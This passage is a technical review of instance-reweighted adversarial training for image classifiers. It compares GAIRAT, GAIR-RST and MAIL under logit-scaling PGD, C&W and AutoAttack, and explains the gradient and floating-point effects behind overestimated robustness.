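The "reported" columns are the GAIRAT paper's medians over five networks at the last checkpoint, while each α = 10 figure comes from a single network. Hitaj and colleagues do not state which checkpoint of their retrained network they attacked. Their sweep over α is therefore better evidence, because it compares each network with itself and includes α = 1.

The standard adversarial training row mixes networks from two sources. The reported figures come from networks trained for the GAIRAT paper, but Hitaj and colleagues ran their α = 10 attack on the public network from Mądry and colleagues. Croce and Hein had run 100-step PGD with five restarts on a CIFAR-10 network from the same group, probably the same one, and its accuracy was between 44.8% and 46.5%, depending on the step size. GAIRAT's accuracy under logit scaling is one to three percentage points lower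 than that.

That is enough to cancel GAIRAT's seven-point lead, but it doesn't quite support the report's statement that GAIRAT is more vulnerable than standard adversarial training. All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and another attack could lower one network's accuracy more than the other's.

The α = 10 figures for AT and FAT are a poor measure of those networks' robustness, because ordinary PGD finds many more adversarial images than the scaled attack does. FAT also does slightly better under PGD+ than under PGD-20, although PGD+ is normally the stronger attack. This suggests that the scaled attack is malfunctioning on FAT.

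The abstract reports a fall in accuracy from 55% to 44%, which is a point larger than the table supports. It also compares the result with GAIRAT's published 59% under AutoAttack, but Hitaj and colleagues did not attack the network behind that figure, which was trained with additional images. They did not run AutoAttack, and only suspect that a GAIRAT network trained on CIFAR-10 alone would be susceptible to it.

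The attack used a single α for all images, chosen by searching for the value that lowered the network's accuracy most on the test images. Tuning on test images is legitimate for an attack, though not for a defence, because an adversarial image remains adversarial however it was found. A more thorough search would have tried every α on each image and counted the image as robust only if all of them failed, which would have given the same or lower accuracy.

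### How scaling changes the gradient

PGD moves each colour value according to the sign of the cross-entropy gradient, so scaling can help only if it changes signs. Croce and Hein give the gradient for unscaled logits. With the constant included, it is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(\alpha z, y) = \alpha\Big[\big(p_y^{(\alpha)}-1\big)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i^{(\alpha)}\,\nabla_x z_i\Big]$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of the probabilities of all the wrong classes. Substituting this gives a more readable form:

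$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(\alpha z, y) = \alpha \sum_{i\ne y} p_i^{(\alpha)}\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each term is a push towards one wrong class, in the direction that most quickly raises that class's logit relative to the correct one. The attack adds up the nine pushes, weighting each by the probability of its class. The sign step discards any common factor, so what matters is each class's share of the total weight:

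$$s_i = \frac{p_i^{(\alpha)}}{1-p_y^{(\alpha)}} = \frac{e^{\alpha z_i}}{\sum_{j\ne y} e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

The correct class's logit has dropped out. The shares depend only on α and on the gaps between the wrong classes.

Suppose an image's correct class has a logit of 2.0, one wrong class has 1.5, and the other eight have 0.5 each. At α = 1, the closest wrong class contributes e^1.5 = 4.48 and the other eight contribute 8 × e^0.5 = 13.19, so the closest class gets 4.48 / 17.67, or 25%, of the attack's push towards wrong classes. The other 75% goes towards classes whose logits are three times as far below the correct class's. At α = 10, the closest wrong class gets over 99.9%.

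The next table shows this for more values of α. Its last two columns give the total weight, 1 − p_y, for the image just described and for one with a correct logit of 6.5 and the same nine wrong logits, which the network classifies far more confidently.

| α | Share of the nearest rival | 1 − p_y, correct logit 2.0 | 1 − p_y, correct logit 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.1% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 25.4% | 0.71 | 0.026 |
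| 3 | 71.5% | 0.24 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 100 | 100% | 2 × 10⁻²² | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |

The change in shares can reverse the direction in which PGD moves a colour value. Suppose that raising one value slightly increases the nearest rival's logit by 1 unit relative to the correct class's, and decreases each of the other eight by 0.5. At α = 1 the weighted sum is 0.254 × 1 − 0.746 × 0.5 = −0.12, so PGD lowers the value, which moves the image away from the only class it had a good chance of reaching. At α = 10 the sum is almost 1, so PGD raises the value.

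As the scaling factor α grows, the direction of the cross-entropy gradient approaches that of the C&W loss, which pushes the input only towards the highest-scoring wrong class. Logit scaling therefore makes cross-entropy behave like a margin-based loss. Scaling is unnecessary with the C&W loss because it never changes the sign of that loss's gradient.

The gradient's direction is a more likely explanation for why scaling helps the attack than its strength. Hitaj and colleagues argue that scaling produces a stronger gradient and restores its flow to the input image, but a PGD step has the same length regardless of the gradient's strength, as long as the gradient isn't zero. The gradient is also unlikely to round to zero when the unscaled logits are this close together, because the wrong classes still hold a large part of the probability.

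### Why a large scale fails on confident networks

The last two columns of the table show why scaling the logits backfires on other networks. Neural networks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the total probability of the wrong classes is less than about half the gap between that value and 1, p_y rounds to exactly 1. This happens once α times the logit margin exceeds roughly 17. The factor p_y − 1 in the first form of the gradient is then 0, so the attack loses the part of the gradient that lowers the correct class's logit.

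If the product exceeds roughly 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes also fall below about 10⁻⁴⁵, the smallest number the format can hold. Every term is then zero, so PGD leaves the image at its starting point. In the example, the confident image loses the first part of its gradient at α = 10 and the entire gradient at α = 100, while the small-margin image keeps its full gradient at α = 10.

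Networks trained with GAIRAT have much smaller logit margins than networks trained with standard adversarial training. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports average margins of 0.72 for GAIRAT and 6.96 for standard adversarial training, measured on attacked CIFAR-10 training images with a WRN-34-10. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises these averages to about 7, which is well inside the safe range for single precision, and about 70, which is far outside it. Margins vary a lot between images, and these are not the networks in the Sapienza experiment, but the difference is large enough to explain why α = 10 helped against GAIRAT and hurt against standard adversarial training.

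Rounding is a more plausible explanation for most of the scaled attack's weakness on standard adversarial training than its focus on a single rival class. The C&W loss also targets one rival class, and on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues it was only about a point weaker than cross-entropy. Scaling the logits by 10 weakened the attack by several points.

### Earlier attacks that divided the logits

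Scaling the logits was an established way to attack networks whose logits were too large. Defensive distillation, a defence from Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature. It then trains a second network of the same size at the same temperature, using the first network's output probabilities as labels. The second network learns logits about T times as large as usual to compensate for the division, which is removed when the network classifies images.

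Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested defensive distillation on handwritten digits with T = 100. The sum of the absolute values of an image's logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one. An existing attack that changes a limited number of pixels succeeded on only 0.45% of images on the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner argued that this attack, which uses the logits directly, treats all changes in them as equally important, even those that hardly affect the probabilities. Using the softmax output instead fixed this but made the gradients vanish, because the logits were so large.

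Carlini and Wagner solved the second problem by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, and they also changed how the attack chooses pixels. The revised attack turned 96.4% of images into a digit of the attacker's choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network, so distillation added no security. They cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

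Dividing the logits by T is the same as multiplying them by α = 1/T, so the attack on distillation used α = 0.01, and the attack on GAIRAT used α = 10, which is a temperature of 0.1.

Croce and Hein repeated the division on a 2019 CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by a factor α of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had next to no effect. Division alone made the estimate of robustness much more accurate. The report on GAIRAT cites this experiment as evidence that increasing the scale reduces the number of zeros in the gradient. The experiment supports the general point that PGD depends on the scale of the logits, but increasing α makes the logits smaller, whereas making them larger helped against GAIRAT.

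In each of these cases the unmodified attack failed because of the scale of the logits, which was too large in the distilled network and the 2019 defence and too small in GAIRAT. An evaluator who only scales logits up, or only scales them down, will miss one of these failures, which is a good reason for the wide sweep in the Sapienza experiment.

### Replication

Kanai and colleagues repeated the attack with α set to 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The accuracy of both GAIRAT and the later method MAIL tended to fall as α rose. The finding therefore does not depend on the one retrained network.

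Their version of GAIRAT also used gentler weights, with λ set to 3 after 50 epochs of equal weighting, compared with 0 in the GAIRAT paper's main experiments. This moves the point at which an image gets half the maximum weight from κ = 5 to κ = 8, so only images that stay correctly classified through nearly every PGD step lose most of their weight. The trend still appeared.

The same experiment showed that logit scaling is not the worst-case attack, so ranking defences by it can be misleading. Kanai and colleagues had proposed their own loss, SOVR, which replaces cross-entropy on the images with the smallest logit margins. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, SOVR had the lowest accuracy of all the methods under logit scaling, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower still. Kanai and colleagues attribute SOVR's low ranking to the other methods' high resistance to PGD, since SOVR's accuracy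 did not consistently fall as α rose.

### Attacks that set the scale themselves

A fixed α suits some images better than others, and several later attacks try to avoid searching for α. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022), Xu, Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary PGD is sensitive to the scale of the logits. They multiplied the logits of a network trained with TRADES by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and the accuracy measured by PGD changed markedly although the classifier's decisions stayed the same.

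Their alternative, SI-PGD, ignores the size of the logits. Apart from a constant offset, the logit for a class is the length of the feature vector from the second-to-last layer times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. SI-PGD computes cross-entropy from the cosine alone, which always lies between −1 and 1 and does not change when the logits are scaled. In the TRADES experiment, SI-PGD gave stable results at every scale.

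However, SI-PGD multiplies the cosines by a factor s before the softmax, which affects the shares in the same way as α. Xu and colleagues introduce s for numerical stability. With s = 1, the nearest rival would get only 48% of the weight even if its cosine were 1 and those of the eight other wrong classes were −1. So the attack does not depend on the network's scale, but it does depend on the attacker's choice of s. The cosine also leaves out the lengths of the weight vectors and the offsets, which help determine the network's answer, so raising a wrong class's cosine above the correct one's does not guarantee a misclassification.

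A second approach uses each image's logits to choose its scale. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier loss called MIFPE, which divides the logits by the gap between the two largest. In the example with a correct logit of 2.0, the gap is 0.5, so MIFPE uses a scale of 2. If PGD narrows the gap to 0.05, the scale becomes 20.

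Yu and colleagues derive a more exact scale, written c here. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, they focus on the part of the gradient that pushes the second-largest logit towards the largest. Its size is proportional to

$$c\,\big(1-p_y^{(c)}\big)$$

This product is small when c is tiny, because of the first factor, and when c is large, because the second factor shrinks exponentially. It is largest at an intermediate c, where a rounding error of fixed size does the least damage. The T-MIFPE loss recomputes the best scale before every PGD step.

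A 100-step PGD attack with plain cross-entropy left 79.12% accuracy on the 2019 CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein had rescaled by hand. The same attack with T-MIFPE left 40.12%, and AutoAttack left 39.77%. The exact scale improved on MIFPE by less than 0.2 points on every network tested, so most of the benefit comes from having roughly the right scale.

The paper does not test the formula on GAIRAT or any similar reweighted network, and a scale that minimises rounding error is not necessarily the best one against GAIRAT. For the example image with a correct logit of 2.0, the formula gives a scale of about 1.8, at which the nearest rival has 43% of the weight, which is better than 25% but far below the 99.96% at α = 10. The scale would grow as PGD approached the decision boundary, so the attack might still focus on the rival in time.

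The closest case in their results is MMA training, a 2020 method that adjusts the perturbation bound separately for each training image. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 47.69% accuracy under a plain cross-entropy attack, 47.05% under T-MIFPE and 39.76% under AutoAttack, so better scaling closed only 0.64 points of the 7.93-point gap between cross-entropy and AutoAttack.

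## GAIRAT under margin-based attacks and AutoAttack

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that ResNet-18 accuracy drops to around 40% under C&W with both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training, but the remark appears among the training details in an appendix.

Taken at face value, the remark means that GAIRAT had no advantage over standard adversarial training on that network under C&W. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between attacks. They trained the networks on images from PGD, which raises cross-entropy, while C&W raises a different loss. They call this a common defect of empirical defences, whose robustness is tested with attacks, not proved, and leave it to future work. If they are right, the two methods should lose about the same amount under C&W, because both use the same PGD attack to generate training images.

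According to Hitaj and colleagues, the GAIRAT team pointed to a 200-step PGD attack in ICLR's public peer review on OpenReview. That attack raises cross-entropy, so it could not show how GAIRAT would do against a margin-based attack.

Like the paper, the GAIRAT code repository gives no AutoAttack accuracy for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. It lists their PGD-20 and PGD+ accuracy, and reports AutoAttack accuracy only for GAIR-RST, the variant with extra data. The repository also includes an invitation to attack "our defense models", but the trained network available for download is GAIR-RST, so anyone who wanted to attack plain GAIRAT had to train it first.

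### Attack-by-attack accuracy on CIFAR-10

The most detailed figures for plain GAIRAT come from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, who introduced the later method MAIL and used GAIRAT as one of their baselines. They trained each method five times with different random seeds, using ten-step PGD and a bound of 8/255, and gave GAIRAT the weight function and settings that its authors had suggested. Then they ran four attacks: PGD with 100 steps, APGD-CE (the cross-entropy attack from AutoAttack), C&W, and the full AutoAttack. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

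| Network | Method | Clean | PGD-100 | APGD-CE | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AT | 84.86 | 48.91 | 47.70 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 50.95 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| WRN-32-10 | AT | 87.80 | 49.43 | 49.12 | 53.38 | 48.46 |
| WRN-32-10 | GAIRAT | 86.30 | 58.74 | 55.64 | 45.57 | 40.30 |

On ResNet-18, GAIRAT leads standard adversarial training by 5.90 points under PGD-100 but trails it by 11.55 points under AutoAttack. On the larger network, it leads by 9.31 points under PGD-100 and trails by 8.16 points under AutoAttack.

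The columns in between show that most of the damage specific to GAIRAT comes from replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin, and little of it from AutoAttack's targeted attacks or gradient-free search. On ResNet-18, APGD-CE, which maximizes the same loss as PGD, lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by a further 3.86 points and standard adversarial training's by 1.21, so GAIRAT keeps a smaller lead. Under the C&W loss, GAIRAT's accuracy is 11.09 points lower than under APGD-CE, while standard adversarial training's is 3.91 points higher. AutoAttack then lowers both by almost the same amount, 6.51 points for GAIRAT and 6.71 for standard adversarial training. WRN-32-10 shows the same pattern, with drops of 5.27 and 4.92 points in this last step.

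Wang and colleagues tested six existing methods, including TRADES, MART and FAT. On both networks, GAIRAT had the highest accuracy of the six under PGD-100 and the lowest under AutoAttack. On ResNet-18, its accuracy under AutoAttack was more than ten percentage points below that of FAT, the next lowest.

A faulty reimplementation probably does not explain GAIRAT's poor result. The retrained WRN-32-10 networks reached 58.74% under PGD-100, slightly above the 57.81% that Zhang and colleagues reported for their best checkpoints under PGD-20, even though the PGD-100 attack used five times as many steps and a marginally larger bound. Bo Han, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama co-wrote both the GAIRAT and MAIL papers, so the test was not fully independent, and a poor result for GAIRAT helped the case for MAIL. But their involvement also means that the team included people who knew how to train GAIRAT.

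The figures also fit the logit-scaling result, in which Hitaj and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of a WRN-32-10 trained with GAIRAT to 43.27%. Under AutoAttack, the networks of Wang and colleagues score about three points lower. In this comparison, GAIRAT and standard adversarial training share a training recipe and are tested against the same attacks, and GAIRAT is clearly less robust.

### The mismatch explanation

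These results count against the explanation in the GAIRAT paper. Standard adversarial training also learns only from PGD images, yet Wang and colleagues found it more accurate under C&W than under PGD-100, by 2.70 points on ResNet-18 and 3.95 on WRN-32-10. GAIRAT was less accurate under C&W, by 14.95 and 13.17 points. The two methods differ in how they weight training examples, so the weighting is probably the cause.

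Training on C&W images does not look like a simple remedy either. Wang and colleagues tried it with MAIL, which also gives larger weights to images near the decision boundary. When they replaced the PGD training images with C&W ones, the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 44.22% to 37.20%. If the problem were a mismatch between training and test attacks, accuracy should have risen, at least against the margin-based parts of AutoAttack.

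Zhang and colleagues reported that the accuracy of standard adversarial training fell to around 40% under C&W, while Wang and colleagues measured 51.61% on the same architecture. Robust overfitting is a plausible reason for the gap. Zhang and colleagues first cut the learning rate at epoch 30 of 100, which left 70 epochs for the network to overfit. Wang and colleagues waited until epoch 75 and used a weight penalty seven times as strong, a setup they describe as partly a protection against overfitting. GAIRAT's accuracy under C&W was nearly the same in both papers, at around 40% and 39.86%. The remark in the appendix was therefore accurate about GAIRAT, but it made standard adversarial training look just as fragile.

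Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the step count κ misjudges which images are vulnerable, so they replace it with a probability margin. The second is that GAIRAT "probably" has obfuscated gradients, since stronger attacks lower its accuracy. This is weak evidence, because stronger attacks lower the accuracy of every network. The size of the drop is better evidence that PGD was failing on GAIRAT.

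The term "obfuscated gradients" fits GAIRAT only loosely, because C&W relies on gradients, like PGD, and breaks GAIRAT without any special adaptation. The gradients of the logits must therefore still lead to adversarial images, but the cross-entropy loss hides those gradients. An evaluator can expose GAIRAT without a gradient-free attack by changing one line of PGD, the loss.

### Inconsistent figures for the same method

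Wang and colleagues give different AutoAttack figures for GAIRAT on ResNet-18. Their comparison of κ with their probability margin lists 36.32% for standard adversarial training with GAIRAT's weights, which they state is the same method as GAIRAT, while their comparison with other defences lists 33.35%. Both are averages of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.57, and the gap of 2.97 points is about five times that. The PGD-100 figures are closer, at 54.14% and 54.81%. Wang and colleagues also claim improvements of up to 16.68 points under AutoAttack, which implies a third value of 33.92% for the worst method, since their best method reached 50.60%.

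They do not explain these differences. Another entry looks like a typing error, because it gives a defence called adversarial weight perturbation 57.55% clean accuracy on WRN-32-10 and 85.17% on the much smaller ResNet-18. It is sensible to disregard the second decimal place in these tables and to allow a few points either way for GAIRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack. Even the highest figure for GAIRAT, 36.32%, is 8.58 points below standard adversarial training.

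### SVHN and CIFAR-100

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-18 on SVHN, the house-number dataset, and on CIFAR-100, which has photographs like those of CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The accuracies are again averages of five runs, in per cent:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | AT | 93.55 | 54.76 | 46.58 |
| SVHN | GAIRAT | 90.47 | 64.67 | 37.00 |
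| CIFAR-100 | AT | 60.13 | 28.69 | 24.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | GAIRAT | 58.43 | 25.74 | 17.54 |

The PGD result is most misleading on SVHN. GAIRAT is 9.91 points more robust than standard adversarial training under PGD-100 but 9.58 points less robust under AutoAttack, where its accuracy falls from 64.67% to 37.00%. It is also 3.08 points less accurate on clean images. Zhang and colleagues had found the reverse on SVHN, where GAIRAT prevented a late decline in clean accuracy. That benefit may have depended on when the learning rate was first cut, which was epoch 30 for Zhang and colleagues and epoch 75 for Wang and colleagues.

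On CIFAR-100, GAIRAT also trails standard adversarial training under PGD-100, by 2.95 points. Wang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that the flaws of κ matter more on difficult tasks. Reweighting doesn't guarantee high accuracy under PGD. Its effect under AutoAttack is more consistent, with GAIRAT scoring lowest of the six existing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. In relative terms, its AutoAttack accuracy is 29% below that of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100, compared with 21% on SVHN and 26% on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture.

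### GAIR-TRADES and GAIR-MART

GAIRAT's weights do less harm in methods whose loss has a second term. Wang and colleagues also applied them to TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The next table compares the results with those of the unweighted methods, in per cent. The row for standard adversarial training uses 36.32% because that figure comes from the same comparison as the other weighted figures.

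| Base method | PGD-100, equal weights | PGD-100, GAIRAT weights | AutoAttack, equal weights | AutoAttack, GAIRAT weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 48.91 | 54.14 | 44.90 | 36.32 |
| MART | 53.50 | 53.16 | 48.40 | 46.00 |
| TRADES | 52.66 | 51.67 | 48.10 | 44.40 |

Under AutoAttack, the instance weights reduce robust accuracy by 8.58 points for standard adversarial training, 3.70 for TRADES and 2.40 for MART. The drop for MART is smaller than the unexplained gap between the two GAIRAT figures, so it may not be real.

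GAIR-TRADES and GAIR-MART keep most of their robustness, unlike GAIRAT, probably because they reweight only part of the loss. GAIRAT's only loss term is the weighted cross-entropy, so a guarded image with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the update. In GAIR-TRADES, the weight multiplies the cross-entropy on the clean image, but the guarded image still contributes in full through the KL term. GAIR-MART also leaves the KL term and a margin term at their usual strength.

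The PGD columns contradict the GAIRAT paper. Zhang and colleagues reported that the weights improved both methods under PGD-20, by 6.89 points for GAIR-TRADES, but here the weights slightly lower PGD-100 accuracy in both. The larger GAIR-TRADES networks in the original experiment may explain some of the difference. The two papers may also have tested different methods under one name. Wang and colleagues call their weighted version of TRADES equivalent to GAIR-TRADES, but in their own MAIL variant of TRADES the weight multiplies the KL term. If they put GAIRAT's weights in the same place, they were not testing GAIR-TRADES as Zhang and colleagues defined it. With either placement, one loss term would still have covered every image, so the argument about guarded images holds.

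### GAIR-RST and the published 59.64%

Zhang and colleagues published one strong AutoAttack result, 59.64% on CIFAR-10, for GAIR-RST. This is 19 points above what Wang and colleagues measured for GAIRAT on a network of similar size, but GAIR-RST differs from GAIRAT in its data, base loss, training attacks and use of the weights.

The base method is robust self-training (RST), which Yair Carmon and colleagues introduced in 2019. They collected extra images from a large web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, trained an ordinary classifier to label them, and kept 500,000. Together with the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, this gives eleven times the usual amount of training data. RST then trains on all of it with the TRADES loss. GAIR-RST changes only the KL part:

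$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\Big\{w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde x),f(x)\big)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde x_{\mathrm{CW}}),f(x)\big)\Big\}$$

Here x̃ is the image after ten steps of PGD, x̃_CW is the same image after a C&W attack, and w is the GAIRAT weight before any normalisation over the batch. The two weights, w and 1 − w, sum to 1 for every image, whatever its κ. For K = 10 and λ = 0 they are:

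| κ | Weight of the image in GAIRAT | Weight of its PGD version in GAIR-RST | Weight of its C&W version in GAIR-RST | Total in GAIR-RST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 | 1 |

GAIR-RST therefore gives an image at κ = 10 as much weight as one at κ = 0. In a batch of ten images with six at κ = 10, those six get 60% of the total weight, as in standard adversarial training, whereas GAIRAT gives them 0.009%.

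Collecting the terms differently makes the relation to RST plain:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde x),f(x)\big)}_{\text{the RST loss}}+\beta(1-w)\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde x_{\mathrm{CW}}),f(x)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde x),f(x)\big)\Big]$$

The geometry value affects only the last term, which is the difference between the KL values from the two attacks on the same image. For an attackable image, 1 − w is close to 0, so the loss is nearly that of RST. For a guarded image, the KL value from C&W almost entirely replaces the one from PGD. If both attacks produced the same KL value, the GAIR-RST loss would equal the RST loss.

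GAIR-RST uses κ to choose which attack to train on, without down-weighting any image, and it uses the C&W attack on images that PGD fails to break. This is reasonable, and perhaps better than GAIRAT's approach, since an image that survives PGD may still be misclassified under a margin-based attack. But it is close to the opposite of GAIRAT's premise that guarded images waste the network's capacity. It also trains the network on the type of attack that revealed GAIRAT's weakness, because the targeted DLR attack in AutoAttack also lowers the logit margin.

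The relevant baseline for GAIR-RST is RST, which uses the same extra data and WRN-28-10 architecture. The GAIRAT code repository lists AutoAttack results for both from Croce and Hein's public leaderboard. RST has 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% under AutoAttack, while GAIR-RST has 89.36% and 59.64%. GAIR-RST therefore gains 0.11 points of robust accuracy, or 11 of the 10,000 test images, and loses 0.33 points of clean accuracy. Across the five runs of each method on WRN-32-10, Wang and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.46 points under AutoAttack, so retraining RST and GAIR-RST could easily reverse their order.

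The comparison also used slightly different perturbation bounds. The AutoAttack run on GAIR-RST used a bound of 0.031, the same as in training, and the one on RST used 8/255, which is about 0.0314. On the scale from 0 to 255, these bounds are 7.905 and 8. The difference is small, but so is GAIR-RST's gain over RST. GAIR-RST's accuracy falls from 89.36% with no attack to 59.64% at 7.905, an average of 3.76 points per unit. At that rate, raising the bound to 8 would lower its accuracy by another 0.36 points to about 59.3%, just below RST's. This is a rough estimate, since accuracy need not fall in a straight line.

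The repository describes GAIR-RST as the best publicly available WRN-28-10 model in both generalisation and robustness. However, its own table lists a public 2020 model by Wu and colleagues with higher accuracy under AutoAttack (60.04%), and RST with higher clean accuracy. Neither beats GAIR-RST on both measures.

Training GAIR-RST with w fixed at 0.5 would show whether κ contributes anything, because this keeps the extra data and both attacks but ignores the geometry value. Applying GAIRAT's original weights to plain adversarial training with the same 500,000 images would show whether those weights hold up under AutoAttack when there is more data. Zhang and colleagues report neither experiment.

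## MAIL: weighting by probability margin

Wang and colleagues blamed GAIRAT's weakness on the step count κ, so their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), still weights examples unequally but computes the weights from the network's softmax probabilities. They presented it at NeurIPS 2021 in three versions, built on standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART.

### The case against κ

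With ten PGD steps, κ can take only eleven values, so an average of about 4,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images share each one. The most problematic value is the highest, κ = 10, which should include only the safest images. Wang and colleagues plotted the number of CIFAR-10 images at each value and found some vulnerable images in that group too. They concede that the share looks low, but GAIRAT gives the whole group almost no weight, and they argue that this lowers accuracy under C&W.

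κ also depends on the path that the attack takes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with one image that PGD attacked for 50 steps. The loss stopped rising at about step 14 and the network never made a mistake, so the image got κ = 50, which marks it as very safe. They then attacked it with a stronger variant called LM-PGD, for line-search and momentum PGD. At each step, LM-PGD looks for the step size that raises the loss most, and it carries 0.8 of its previous movement into the next one. The loss kept rising after step 14, and LM-PGD fooled the network at step 15. (The figure's caption puts κ for this attack at 14.)

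The example shows that PGD can get stuck on a vulnerable image. Wang and colleagues define path-dependence to mean that κ can differ between two attacks with the same start and end point. The example is weaker evidence for this, because only one of the attacks reached an adversarial image. It also covers only one image. LM-PGD is not a substitute for counting PGD steps, because its steps differ in length and it still follows the gradient along one path.

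Wang and colleagues also grouped training images by κ and compared the groups' probability margins. Images with κ = 7 and κ = 9 had similar typical margins, and every group had a wide spread with many outliers. They interpreted this as instability in κ, but the plot shows only that the two measures disagree, and either could be the less accurate.

### Three probability margins

The probability margin (PM) is the softmax probability of the correct class minus the largest probability of any other class:

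$$\mathrm{PM}(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{j\ne y} p_j(x)$$

It lies between −1 and 1. It is 0 on the decision boundary and negative when the network is wrong. Wang and colleagues define three versions, where x is the clean image and x̃ the attacked one:

- PM-nat is the margin of the clean image, PM(x).
- PM-adv is the margin of the attacked image after the last PGD step, PM(x̃).
- PM-dif is the fall in the correct class's probability between the clean image and the attacked image at step κ.

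Suppose the network gives a clean photograph of a cat a probability of 0.70 for cat and 0.20 for dog, so PM-nat is 0.5. If ten PGD steps change the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.60, PM-adv is −0.3. If the network first misclassifies the photograph at a PGD step where the probability of cat is 0.42, PM-dif is 0.28.

MAIL computes margins from probabilities rather than logits because softmax puts all classes on the same scale. If the average distance to the boundary, measured in logits, were 10 for one class and 100 for another, a single weighting rule would treat the two classes very differently.

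PM-dif has a flaw that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. All three margins are supposed to be larger for safer images. PM-dif is when PGD succeeds, because it then measures how far the correct class's probability had to fall to reach the boundary. But if PGD fails and that probability only drops from 0.99 to 0.97, PM-dif is 0.02, which would mark a very safe image as one of the most vulnerable. They left PM-dif out of their experiments because of its different range and its similarity to PM-nat.

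"Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training" describes the margins as independent of the attack's path, but this is fully true only of PM-nat. PM-adv depends on where PGD ends up. For the image that PGD could not break in 50 steps, PM-adv would be positive, so the image would again look safe.

PM-adv also judges difficulty by the network's output on the attacked image, an approach Zhang and colleagues had argued against. With only two classes, PM-adv equals 2p − 1, where p is the correct class's probability. Cross-entropy also depends only on p, so in this case the MAIL weight is a function of the loss it multiplies, much like the factor in focal loss.

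### From margin to weight

MAIL turns the margin into a weight with a sigmoid function:

$$w = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}$$

β is the margin at which the weight is one half, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. MAIL then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the batch. The burn-in period lasts 74 epochs, until the learning rate first drops. Wang and colleagues use PM-adv in their main experiments.

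The three versions put the weight on different parts of the loss. MAIL-AT multiplies the cross-entropy on the attacked image, its only loss term. MAIL-TRADES multiplies the KL term and leaves the cross-entropy on the clean image alone:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + 5\,\tilde w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde x),f(x)\big)$$

where w̃ is the rescaled weight. MAIL-MART multiplies MART's cross-entropy on the attacked image, along with a second term that penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class, and puts no MAIL weight on the KL term.

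The settings differ as well. MAIL-AT uses γ = 10 and β = −0.5, while MAIL-TRADES and MAIL-MART use γ = 2 and β = 0. The training commands that Wang and colleagues published with their code use the same values for MAIL-AT and MAIL-TRADES. The weights before rescaling are:

| PM | MAIL-AT (γ = 10, β = −0.5) | MAIL-TRADES and MAIL-MART (γ = 2, β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.000045 | 0.27 |
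| 0 | 0.0067 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.993 | 0.88 |

MAIL-AT gives the most vulnerable possible image over three million times the weight of the safest, while MAIL-TRADES gives it about 7 times the weight. For example, a batch of ten images might have six with a margin of 0.5, two with a margin of 0 and two with a margin of −0.5. The six safe images get 0.03% of the total weight in MAIL-AT, 40% in MAIL-TRADES and 60% with equal weights. The two images at −0.5 get 98.7% in MAIL-AT and 36% in MAIL-TRADES. Unlike MAIL-TRADES, MAIL-AT nearly discards the safe images, as GAIRAT does.

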